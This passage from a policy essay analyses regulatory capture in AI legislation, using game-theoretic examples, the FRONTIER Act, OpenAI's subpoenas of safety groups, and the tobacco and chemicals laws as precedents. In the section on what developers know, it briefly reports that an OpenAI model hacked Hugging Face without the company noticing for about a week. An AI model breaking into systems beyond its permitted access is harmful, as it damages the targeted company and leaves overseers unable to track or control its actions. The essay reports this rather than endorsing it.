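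The largest developer now pays $20 million without driving any competitor out of the market, and it may even lose customers to small rivals that don't have to test. Yandle's list of signs that bootleggers are at work includes grandfather clauses and stricter requirements for newcomers than for existing firms. AI laws with revenue thresholds do the reverse by placing the most duties on the biggest companies. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest accusation, that large developers support these laws to drive out start-ups.

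This doesn't rule out subtler versions of the view. The firm with $550 million in revenue still pays 18 times as large a share of its revenue as the firm with $10 billion. Revenue can also be a poor guide to what a developer can afford. A laboratory in the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act might earn $20 million a year and spend $350 million. A $20 million compliance bill would equal all of its revenue but less than 6% of its spending.

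Some duties are also harder for one business model than another. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who let anyone download their models often can't monitor how people use them. A company that keeps its models on its own servers could support compulsory monitoring knowing it could easily comply, while a rival of the same size with downloadable models would have serious difficulty. A revenue threshold would not fix this because it distinguishes firms only by size.

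Large developers might also gain from a law that is too weak. Suppose a set of state laws would cost a developer $60 million a year, and a federal law that overrides them would cost $20 million. The developer can sincerely support the federal law and save $40 million a year. Its competitors would save money too, so they have no reason to object. For AI, this form of capture seems more likely than an attack on small firms, and harder to detect, because the companies really are asking for regulation.

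### The accusation against AI developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a government agency should license AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Microsoft and Google also called for regulation. Yandle applied his theory to them in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He thinks Altman plays both parts, because Altman appeals to human survival like a Baptist and, as a potential bootlegger, could benefit from helping to set the standards that everyone else must meet. Yandle accepts that the appeal may be altruistic and doesn't claim to know.

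In Reason, he worries more about regulation as a continuous process in which companies, campaigners and officials meet. His example is regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out new products with regulators. Companies might learn what their competitors are developing, and radically new products might never appear. (Cooperation between developers also raises antitrust questions.) He would apparently worry less about fixed rules, although he made his name criticising them.

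The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a fuller case. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that developers may share their concerns. But in its view, repeated meetings with advocates shape how lawmakers see an unfamiliar technology and lead them to concentrate on possible harms and controls. Industry experts can then bend those controls in their own favour, because lawmakers depend on them for technical knowledge and entrepreneurs who haven't started their companies yet have no lobbyists.

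The R Street Institute points to competition as a reason developers would want rules that suit them. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with another ten close behind, and the institute estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80% since 2023. Established companies under this pressure may ask the state for protection. They may also expect harsher laws if they stay out of the debate.

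All this shows that large firms have a motive and an opportunity to shape the rules, but it doesn't include a case in which a large developer and a safety group obtained a provision that demonstrably hurt smaller firms. The strict proposals the R Street Institute mentions, such as pausing the construction of data centres or letting governments seize the assets of companies that seem to be building superintelligent AI, aren't obvious examples of what large developers want. Ball, who also opposes a central regulator, thinks technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other industries, such as law, medicine and media, which have reasons to fear AI and could lobby a single powerful regulator to restrict it.

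### Private governance as the alternative

The R Street Institute would rather leave much of the work to private bodies. It argues that developers and users know more about particular models than legislators do, and that a private body that gives worthless assurances will lose customers. It names insurers and credit-rating agencies as precedents. Credit-rating agencies are an awkward choice, since they gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the companies issuing those securities had paid for the ratings.

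Ball's proposal is meant to address this problem. A government commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would set safety and security standards and audit its members every year. In return, members would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models to harm people. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose this protection.

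Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a private regulator's licence for negligence, and every company it had certified would lose protection at once. Suppose a lenient regulator saves each member $8 million a year, losing protection would cost a member $200 million, and each member has a 2% chance each year of causing a harm that brings the regulator down. For a single member the expected loss is $4 million, so leniency is a bargain. With three members, the chance that at least one of them causes such a harm is

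1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

and each faces an expected loss of about $11.8 million. They would do better to join a stricter regulator.

The weakness of these calculations is that they assume the commission would revoke a private regulator's licence. If three of the five largest developers had joined the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. Developers might reasonably expect the commission to back down, so the threat might not deter them. Certification also has fixed costs, so large developers may find it easier to buy the legal protection than small ones, although Ball hopes that specialised private regulators would serve start-ups.

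Writers who worry about regulatory capture disagree about how much to rely on the courts. Dickinson prefers general legal principles, such as liability for harm, because laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. Yandle likewise notes that judges applying common law sometimes shut polluters down, and that national industries couldn't use common law to form cartels. Ball thinks that juries without expertise would set unpredictable standards for AI, and that developers shouldn't be liable for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. On Dickinson's and Yandle's views, the liability protection Ball favors looks like something companies would seek for their own benefit.

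The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips. According to Ball, it has often had support from both parties in Congress but still hasn't received enough money to do the job properly. If he's right, broad political support doesn't reliably bring enough funding, which should trouble supporters of joint alliances.

### What companies tell regulators

One way a company could capture a regulator is by supplying so much complicated material that officials end up seeing the problem its way. Researchers call this information capture.

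Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for evidence of this in public comments. They collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, removed very short comments and mass mailings, and kept 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

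Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. They weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

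Tran and colleagues note that the industry still has enormous advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They couldn't measure whether the citations affected any regulator, since many of the proposals hadn't led to a rule. A citation count is also a rough measure of information, because a developer's comment might describe unpublished test results and cite nothing. Comparing comments at equal length removes the effect of volume, which is part of information capture. The business category covers companies of every kind, so a handful of frontier developers could behave quite differently without changing the average.

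The study is still useful because it tests a specific claim about capture that could have turned out to be true. Much of the wider debate relies on observing that a company likes a rule. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that a match between a rule and one group's preferences doesn't establish capture. They cite a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues for the more basic concern that regulators need expertise AI companies are often best placed to produce.

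### Giving public-interest groups powers of their own

Keeping companies at a distance would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue in *Tripartism* that the conditions that help firms and agencies cooperate also help firms capture agencies. An official who has some discretion and deals with the same company for years can agree on sensible solutions with it, or corrupt ones. To reduce the risk of corruption, agencies can rotate their staff and limit their discretion, but this also makes sensible solutions harder to reach.

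Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which gives public-interest groups three powers: access to the agency's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the power to sue if the agency doesn't act. The False Claims Act already gives private citizens in America something like the third power, by letting them sue companies that defraud the government. Ayres and Braithwaite report that citizens brought a rash of cases, largely against defence contractors, after Congress strengthened the Act.

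Their model builds on earlier work by Scholz. The firm complies or evades, and the agency is flexible or strict. A strict agency punishes evasion, but it may also penalise a firm that complies in good faith, for example over technicalities. With invented payoffs, the firm's first and the agency's second, the game looks like this:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
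| Firm evades | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

An agency that considers only its own payoff will be strict whatever the firm does. The firm expects this, so it evades, and each side gets 3 when both would prefer 5.

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a matter of degree. A captured agency gives some weight α to the firm's payoff and the remaining weight to its own, so it values each outcome at

α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × agency's payoff

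At α = 0.3, the agency values flexibility toward a complying firm at 5 and strictness at 4.2, so it is flexible. It values flexibility toward an evading firm at 1.8 and strictness at 3, so it is strict. The firm now does best by complying, and both sides get 5. A little capture has made both better off because the agency now considers the costs it imposes on the firm.

At α = 0.6 the agency is too sympathetic to the firm to punish evasion, because it values letting an evader off at 3.6 and punishing it at 3. The firm therefore evades and gets 6, while the agency, which stands for the public in this game, gets 0.

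A watchdog can block this second outcome without disturbing the first. Suppose a public-interest group sees the file and embarrasses the agency whenever the agency lets an evader off, lowering the agency's payoff by 1 unit. Leniency is now worth 2.6 to the agency, less than the 3 it gets from punishing, and the firm goes back to complying. If the agency still does nothing, the group can sue, which reduces the firm's payoff from 6 to 3. The group has no reason to object when the firm complies and the agency is flexible. A seat in the negotiations helps the group tell the two kinds of deal apart before anyone signs.

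### When the watchdog fails

Firms can try to win over the watchdog as well. If they succeed, it stays quiet, and the firm's payoff from evasion is 6 again. *Tripartism* answers this partly with contestability, the idea from economics that an established company may behave well if others could easily enter its market. Other groups could likewise threaten to replace a watchdog that firms had won over. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to join only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew it might turn up later.

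An over-zealous watchdog causes the opposite problem. If it sues firms that are complying in good faith, those firms get a payoff of 0 in the example, when they could get 3 by evading, so they stop complying and the original outcome returns. Giving a group more power therefore helps only if the group can accept a reasonable deal.

This makes the choice of group important. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two proposals. In one, political parties would say in their election platforms which groups they would empower. In the other, every citizen would get a voucher to assign to a group. Nobody has settled how to choose in AI, where some safety groups work with developers and others distrust them. A group openly allied with a developer would be a poor choice as that developer's only watchdog.

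Competitors could also do some of the monitoring. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest regulating only part of an industry in some cases, so that the unregulated firms limit the damage if the regulation turns out badly. AI laws with revenue thresholds have roughly this structure. Exempt small developers have less to fear from the regulator than large developers do, so they may be more willing to complain about a sweetheart deal, unless they hope to sell to or work with the company involved.

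The case for tripartism in Ayres and Braithwaite's 1991 article is purely theoretical, as they say themselves, and they call for others to find out where it holds. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't test it well, because a safety group would have to persuade an attorney general to act. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest letting firms write their own rules, as the Act would with safety frameworks, but they want the government to approve each firm's rules before enforcing them. A seat in the negotiations would be most useful to a safety group before that approval, while it could still object to a framework that promises very little.

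## The view that safety groups should press for regulation without the developers

Some campaigners want strong AI regulation written without help from the companies it covers. They think joining the negotiations over one firm's safety framework would be too late, because by then legislators have already decided how much the firms can write for themselves.

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the leaders of the US Senate a letter about what a federal AI law should contain (ARI, 2026). No developer signed it. The signatories include safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, and also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Common Cause, which mostly work on issues other than AI safety.

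The signatories demanded that the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to companies, require independent evaluations of advanced models, and let states pass stricter rules than those in federal law. They accept that companies have made progress on voluntary transparency, but add that it goes only as far as the companies allow.

A developer could agree with all of this, and the letter does not rule out its support, but it would be supporting terms set by others. The FRONTIER Act as introduced only partly meets the first demand, because developers would write their own safety frameworks, subject to government minimums.

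Senators were already negotiating a bill. The day before the letter, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. This is weaker than compulsory evaluation because the secretary could choose not to send auditors. Another part of the measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, whereas a federal floor would let them enforce stricter ones.

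### When a weak law is worse than no law

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that weak regulation can do as much harm as none because it makes the industry's conduct look legitimate. It particularly fears a federal law that requires some basic disclosures and stops states from requiring more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing state laws prevent 10 units of harm. A weak federal law would prevent another 20 and a strong one another 60. With developers' help, campaigners have an 80% chance of getting the weak law. Without it, they have a 25% chance of getting the strong one, and otherwise they get nothing. The expected gains are:

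| Strategy | Federal law leaves state laws alone | Weak federal law overrides state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Work with developers | 16 | 8 |
| Work without them | 15 | 15 |

If state laws survive, working with developers and campaigning without them are about equally good strategies. If developers insist on overriding state laws, working with them achieves half as much, and campaigners should go without them if they think their chance of winning the strong law is above 13%. The letter's third demand, on state laws, therefore largely determines whether a compromise with developers is worth having.

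The example leaves out the possibility of passing a weak law now and strengthening it later. If Yandle is right that these coalitions make rules durable, strengthening the law may be difficult, since its supporters would presumably resist a stricter version as well as repeal.

The AI Now Institute proposes its own rules, including outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before deployment, limits on the data companies can collect, and stronger antitrust enforcement. A large developer seems unlikely to help write the antitrust proposal.

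### The price of a developer's support

A company that supports a bill can threaten to withdraw its support over any amendment. If a safety group believes the bill will fail without the company, the group has to take that threat seriously each time, and the company knows this. The group may then make a series of small concessions, each of which looks better than losing the bill.

OpenAI's letter about California's SB 53 illustrates the terms a developer might ask for. While legislators were negotiating the bill in 2025, the company urged Governor Gavin Newsom's office to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought this could have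 exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says the company didn't oppose SB 53 and only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards.

Both accounts could be sincere. A developer that follows the EU's code might already do much of what California wanted. But California would presumably have lost its own power to punish that developer for stopping, so the change would have weakened enforcement even if the developer behaved no differently that year.

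Groups that depend on a developer may also become reluctant to accuse it. The watchdog in Ayres and Braithwaite's model works only because it is willing to embarrass the agency and take the firm to court. A group that relies on a developer for money, or for access to its models and staff, risks losing that support if it does either.

Money linked to AI developers is available to non-profits. OpenAI's foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). That averages about $195,000 each, more than two and a half times the yearly income of the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog that monitors OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI.

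The recipients work on things like job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Few of them would have had much to say about frontier AI regulation, so the grants aren't evidence that OpenAI has bought anyone's silence. They do mean that the foundation could easily become a major funder of safety groups if it chose to.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Staying independent of a developer has drawbacks too. In 2025 Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the conversion. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that they included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

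Kwon said OpenAI sent the subpoenas to find out whether its competitors were behind these groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He described subpoenaing anyone who joins a lawsuit as routine.

The suspicion isn't absurd, since Musk owns a rival AI company and had a commercial interest in OpenAI's difficulties. In Yandle's terms, OpenAI was asking whether a bootlegger was paying the Baptists. Encode and the Midas Project both say that Musk doesn't fund them.

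The wording of the subpoenas is harder to explain. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine requests to Encode, along with much hostile commentary. Five are about links with Musk, Meta or other named parties. But one covers the identity of every funder, and another covers all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, whether or not they relate to Musk. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate to narrow. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed documents about a safety bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure. Field reports that OpenAI also asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about an earlier California safety bill that Newsom had vetoed.

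The judge also seemed doubtful. She had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but the court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how the requests were relevant. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

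None of this establishes that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, and Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the question either. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The effects on the groups are clearer than the motive. Encode refused to hand over documents, and lawyers working for free saved it thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one said the dispute was the reason.

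Both groups kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoenas. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53, and Calvin publicly rejected its defence (Fortune, 2026). But groups that decided to keep quiet wouldn't appear in the news, so we can't tell how many others the subpoenas deterred.

Calvin held back most of the details of his subpoena until Newsom signed SB 53, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. This complicates the claim that avoiding alliances preserves the freedom to accuse. Encode had no alliance with OpenAI to protect, but it was still careful for a while because it wanted a bill to pass.

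### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI*, Steven Callander (2025), a political economist at Stanford, gives a more general reason to worry about developers' influence. He describes regulation as a race between legislators' learning and the industry's growing political power. Legislators would ideally regulate a new technology before its makers became powerful, but they often can't tell what rules it needs until people have used it widely, and by then the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

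Suppose an industry starts at size 1 and doubles every year. Legislators understand the technology well enough to regulate it when the industry reaches size 8, after three years. The industry can block any law once it reaches size 16, after four years, so legislators have one year to act. If it could block any law at size 4, after two years, legislators would be ready a year too late.

Slowing the industry's growth can give legislators more time to act, but it doesn't change who wins. If the industry doubled only every two years, legislators would be ready after six years and the industry could block them after eight, so they would have two years to act instead of one. But if the industry could block laws at size 4, legislators would still be too late, because their learning and the industry's political power both depend on the industry's size. To change who wins, legislators have to weaken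 the link between the industry's size and its power.

Callander says a group's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic its message is, how much money it has, and where its voters live. These don't always go together, since a company can be enormously valuable but employ few people in few places. Money can partly make up for this. Callander points out that the crypto industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. AI companies and investors seem to have noticed this, and Leading the Future, a political fund they set up to resist regulation, had raised more than $100 million by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder.

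Callander suggests two remedies. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. Rules that require large majorities to change a law would then protect the agency from political pressure. He admits that the industry might capture the agency. The majority rules also protect an agency's legal powers better than its choice of which cases to bring.

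The other remedy is to keep the industry politically divided. Regulation could separate the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products, so that no single group has everything it needs to dominate. Companies with different interests would lobby against each other and, in the process, reveal information about the technology that legislators couldn't otherwise get.

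Callander's argument supports only part of the case for excluding developers. He wants companies to lobby but not to write the rules together. A safety group that sided with one developer against the others would help divide the industry, so by his reasoning the alliance could be a good one, at least until the rest of the industry joined it.

He also describes how established companies can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newer companies then copy those methods so that nobody can use the standards against them, and other approaches go unexplored. An AI law could have this effect, even with a generous exemption for small firms, if its tests assume that every model works the way today's largest models do.

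### Allies among the industry's critics

Campaigners who don't want to rely on developers need other allies. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that they should first seek them among themselves. One camp of AI's critics worries about catastrophe, and another about harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and poor working conditions. According to Arnold and Toner, the second camp often dismisses the first camp's fears as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract from present harms, while the first often treats those harms as trivial. Industry lobbyists oppose both camps.

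Arnold and Toner list policies that each camp could support for its own reasons: more technical staff in government, better ways of measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, and clear liability for harm. Some of these don't need a new regulator. For example, the government could buy only AI systems that an independent auditor had certified, which would give auditors business that didn't depend on developers' goodwill.

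Two years later, the September letter brought together much of the alliance they had in mind. An official of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about human extinction, signed alongside Consumer Reports. The AI Now Institute, which did not sign, wants to go further and build alliances with trade unions and communities fighting data centres. It points out that local campaigns have led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile.

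These campaigns are encouraging for people who want to act without the industry, but regulating models is a different problem. A data centre needs land, water and electricity, which a local government can refuse without knowing how AI works.

There are potential allies on the right, too. A coalition led by Humans First, a conservative group, asked President Trump to order mandatory safety testing of frontier models before release. The signatories include Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon and dozens of pastors and activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They compare powerful AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies can't simply put on the market. A weakness of this request is that the next president could revoke an executive order.

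The Alliance for a Better Future, whose members include the Heritage Foundation and several family-policy groups, campaigns for AI laws and children's safety online. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Like the signatories of the September letter, the Alliance opposes attempts to eliminate state protections. One of its members, the Institute for Family Studies, signed that letter, and one of the institute's staff signed the Humans First letter.

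Conservative groups could supply political support if other developers stay silent. In the earlier example, an agency under a government that listens to business needed other developers' support to punish a large one. A family-policy group doesn't train frontier models, so it needn't worry about being punished next. If its support were worth at least 4 units to that government, the agency would have at least 5.5 units of support against 5 units of political damage, and would bring the case.

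These groups may not have that much influence. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The groups also want different things from a regulator. An agency with a small budget might have to choose between regulating chatbots that harm children and regulating models that could help make a biological weapon, and its supporters could then fight each other.

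### What critics lose without developers

People who favour working with developers reasonably reply that legislators need technical information that mostly belongs to the companies, and that a bill will probably fail if every developer opposes it.

The critics largely accept the point about information. The September letter says that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do, and Arnold and Toner make a similar complaint. Former employees and independent researchers can fill some of the gaps, but their knowledge of a company's newest models quickly goes out of date.

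Developers who ally with safety groups may still not share what they know. Callander cites work with H. Li which finds that legislators struggle to get information about harms from firms that hope to profit from AI, and that more market competition makes this harder. That finding is somewhat at odds with his hope that divided companies will reveal more through lobbying. Developers also don't always know what their own systems are doing. FedScoop reports that in September 2026 ten House members noted that OpenAI had been unaware for about a week that its model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They concluded that Congress couldn't rely on what companies choose to report.

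Legislators could get around the problem by starting with laws that compel disclosure. They don't need to know the results of a company's safety tests to require the company to hand them over. Once they had the information, they could write stricter standards. But this takes time, and according to Callander's argument, the industry would be getting stronger in the meantime.

The point about opposition is harder to answer. In the example of the two strategies, working without developers made sense because campaigners had a 25% chance of getting a strong law. If united opposition cut this to 10%, the expected gain would fall from 15 units to 6. Working with developers would then be better even if the weak law overrode state laws. Such a fall is plausible, since Leading the Future's $100 million is about ten times the minimum that the Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend.

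Critics are more likely to stop bills than to get them passed. In the summer of 2026, more than 130 groups, including a major trade union, urged Congress to reject an earlier proposal by Obernolte and Trahan to freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Stopping such a bill protects the state laws but doesn't create a federal standard.

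Safety groups could also publish their terms first and welcome any developer that accepts them. Anthropic, which has drafted its own federal bill, might accept some of them, and this would divide the industry without letting the company block any of the text. But a developer has less reason to endorse a bill it can't change, so it's possible that none would accept. The groups would then need a majority in both houses of Congress without the industry's help. They would also need either the signature of a president who has suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules or enough votes to override his veto.

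## Whether joint support lasts once a law must be enforced

A safety group that accepts a developer's help may get its law passed and then find that the developer is less keen to see it enforced. Three American laws backed by both companies and campaigners give some idea of how this can happen: a 2009 law regulating tobacco, a 2016 reform of chemicals law, and a 2020 law phasing down HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases found in air conditioners and refrigerators.

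### Tobacco

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make, market and sell tobacco products. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, and Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, both supported the law. According to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, lobbyists for Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, gave members of Congress summaries of the bill before its sponsors introduced it in 2007, which would mean the company had seen the text early. SourceWatch is an activist wiki, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages at the time, so its account isn't neutral.

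The FDA tobacco bill lost some potential supporters. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah opposed it because he thought it had loopholes for big tobacco companies, and he didn't want Philip Morris involved in writing it. SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch*, a list of critical articles, includes one about a Black organisation that withdrew its support because the bill exempted menthol.

Health groups got much of what they wanted. The law banned the labels "light" and "low tar" and gave the FDA control over health claims about tobacco, as The Nation's Health reported. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called it a historic victory in the group's *Congress Sends Historic Tobacco Regulation Bill to President Obama* (2009).

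*Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 critique, points out that the law protects the companies from the states by stopping states from setting most product standards of their own. It makes an exception for fire safety, where states had managed to regulate cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action. The FDA also has to consider whether companies can technically meet a new rule and whether the rule would create a lot of demand for contraband. The critique predicted that companies would use these requirements as grounds for years of lawsuits.

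### Thousands of illegal vapes

Under the law, a company needs FDA's authorisation before it can sell a new tobacco product. Vapes show how badly this has worked, though few people in Congress were probably thinking of them in 2009. HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026) reports that about 6,000 vape products were on sale in the United States in June 2024 and FDA had authorised 41 of them. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 88 enforcement actions by the Justice Department over illegal vapes between 2022 and 2025. About 50 of these added online sellers to a list of unauthorised businesses, and another 20 were legal orders to stop violations.

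That is 22 actions a year against roughly 5,960 unauthorised products. Even if each action had targeted a different product, a product's chance of facing one in a given year would have been about 0.4%. Under the compliance condition, the penalty would have to be about 270 times the cost of complying to deter a seller. This estimate is rough because one action can cover many products and the government has other tools.

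The other enforcement tools add little. FDA (2026) says it has sent more than 800 warning letters to firms and more than 1,000 to retailers over unauthorised tobacco products. A letter can lead to an injunction, a seizure or a fine, but a seller who expects no follow-up loses nothing by ignoring it. FDA and customs officers also seized more than 6 million vapes in 2024 and 2025. Steven Xu, a researcher quoted by HealthDay, calculates that one seizure of about 3 million equalled 4% of the vapes China exported to the United States in a single month. If that month was typical, the seizures over the two years came to about 0.3% of Chinese vape exports to the United States in that period.

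Xu also thinks the Justice Department has too few resources for the number of petrol stations and vape shops that sell these products. Joint support in 2009 evidently didn't produce an enforcement system large enough for the market that developed afterwards.

### The partners divide

On 8 May 2026 the FDA announced that it generally won't prioritise action against an unauthorised vape or nicotine pouch if the maker applied for authorisation on or after 4 November 2021. The FDA must also have accepted and filed the application, which means it contains enough information for scientific review. Most flavoured vapes also need data on their effect on public health. National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) stresses that the products remain illegal. The FDA has therefore made punishment less likely for some companies without any change to the statute.

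Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026), calls the policy a gift to the largest tobacco companies and says the government had taken no substantive action against illegal tobacco products since the previous summer. FDA describes its strategy as aggressive, but the action it was announcing at the time was warning letters to eight retailers. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice report in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (2026) that current and former officials think the policy could bring hundreds more vapes and pouches onto the market.

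Paediatricians, public health groups and parents have sued FDA over the policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* describes the opposite complaint from tobacco companies, with subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds challenging the rule on authorising products before sale. They say FDA takes years longer than the law allows to review their products, while illegal Chinese ones flood the market.

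The companies have a point about delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new product would earn $20 million a year in profit. A six-month review would cost its maker $10 million in lost profit, and a three-year review would cost $60 million. The longer review makes obeying the law six times as expensive, and only companies that wait for permission pay that cost. An AI law that required evaluation before release could cause similar delays if there were too few evaluators.

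Still, the Altria group helped pass the 2009 law that put FDA in charge, and part of the group now wants a court to overturn one of FDA's main rules under that law. Altria has a commercial reason to want FDA to be strict with foreign competitors and lenient with it, since it gains when FDA removes their products and loses when FDA keeps Altria's own products off the shelves.

FDA's policy gives the large companies something close to this, because it makes products under review a lower enforcement priority and increases scrutiny of illicit ones. In June 2026 the agency also proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign tobacco products (FDA 2026). The Campaign also wants action against those products. As with DeSombre's shrimp fishers, the company and the campaigners agree most easily when enforcement targets others.

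We can't conclude that Altria caused the policy, because the Campaign itself points to media reports that the White House pressed FDA to authorise more flavoured vapes. Philip Morris may also never have promised to support strict rules for vapes, in which case it hasn't broken its word. But when a law covers a changing industry, companies will keep introducing products that the law's supporters never discussed, and this seems at least as likely with AI models as with nicotine.

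The Campaign has defended the law for 17 years. Yandle expected campaigners to do the monitoring, and he was right in this case. The Campaign can say that FDA isn't enforcing the law, but it can't bring cases on FDA's behalf.

### Chemicals

Since 2008, the top priority of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical companies, had been to reform the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, according to its *President Signs Bipartisan TSCA Reform, Historic Environmental Legislation*. The council wanted new national standards, which it said would support American manufacturing. The Environmental Defense Fund wanted better protection from hazardous chemicals in products such as clothes, couches and cleaners.

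This bill's history is mildly encouraging for people who worry that companies gain a veto over a bill by supporting it. Environmental Defense Fund's *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* recounts that a Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill in the Senate in March 2015. Amendments then won over four more Democrats, and a committee approved it 15 to 5, with every Republican member in favour. The American Chemistry Council still praised the law when President Obama signed it in June 2016, so the sponsors were able to make concessions to sceptical Democrats without losing the industry's support.

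Other groups were supportive but more cautious. In a letter on the Endocrine Society's website, health organisations called the House and Senate versions the most significant progress in recent years, and urged congressional leaders to keep putting public health first as they negotiated the final text. The House then passed the final text by 403 votes to 12, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Hails Passage of Bi-Partisan Chemical Safety Reform* (2016).

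A vote like that is good evidence of agreement about the text, but very little evidence about enforcement. The Council could have supported the whole statute and still opposed the first serious restriction on a profitable chemical. *TSCA Reform* (2016), a legal analysis dated the day Obama signed the law, concluded that the new law had fixed all or virtually all of the old one's problems, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hadn't yet used its new powers. Better evidence of whether the alliance lasted would be whether EPA finished its chemical reviews on time, what each partner said about the agency's budget, and who sued over its rules.

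### HFCs

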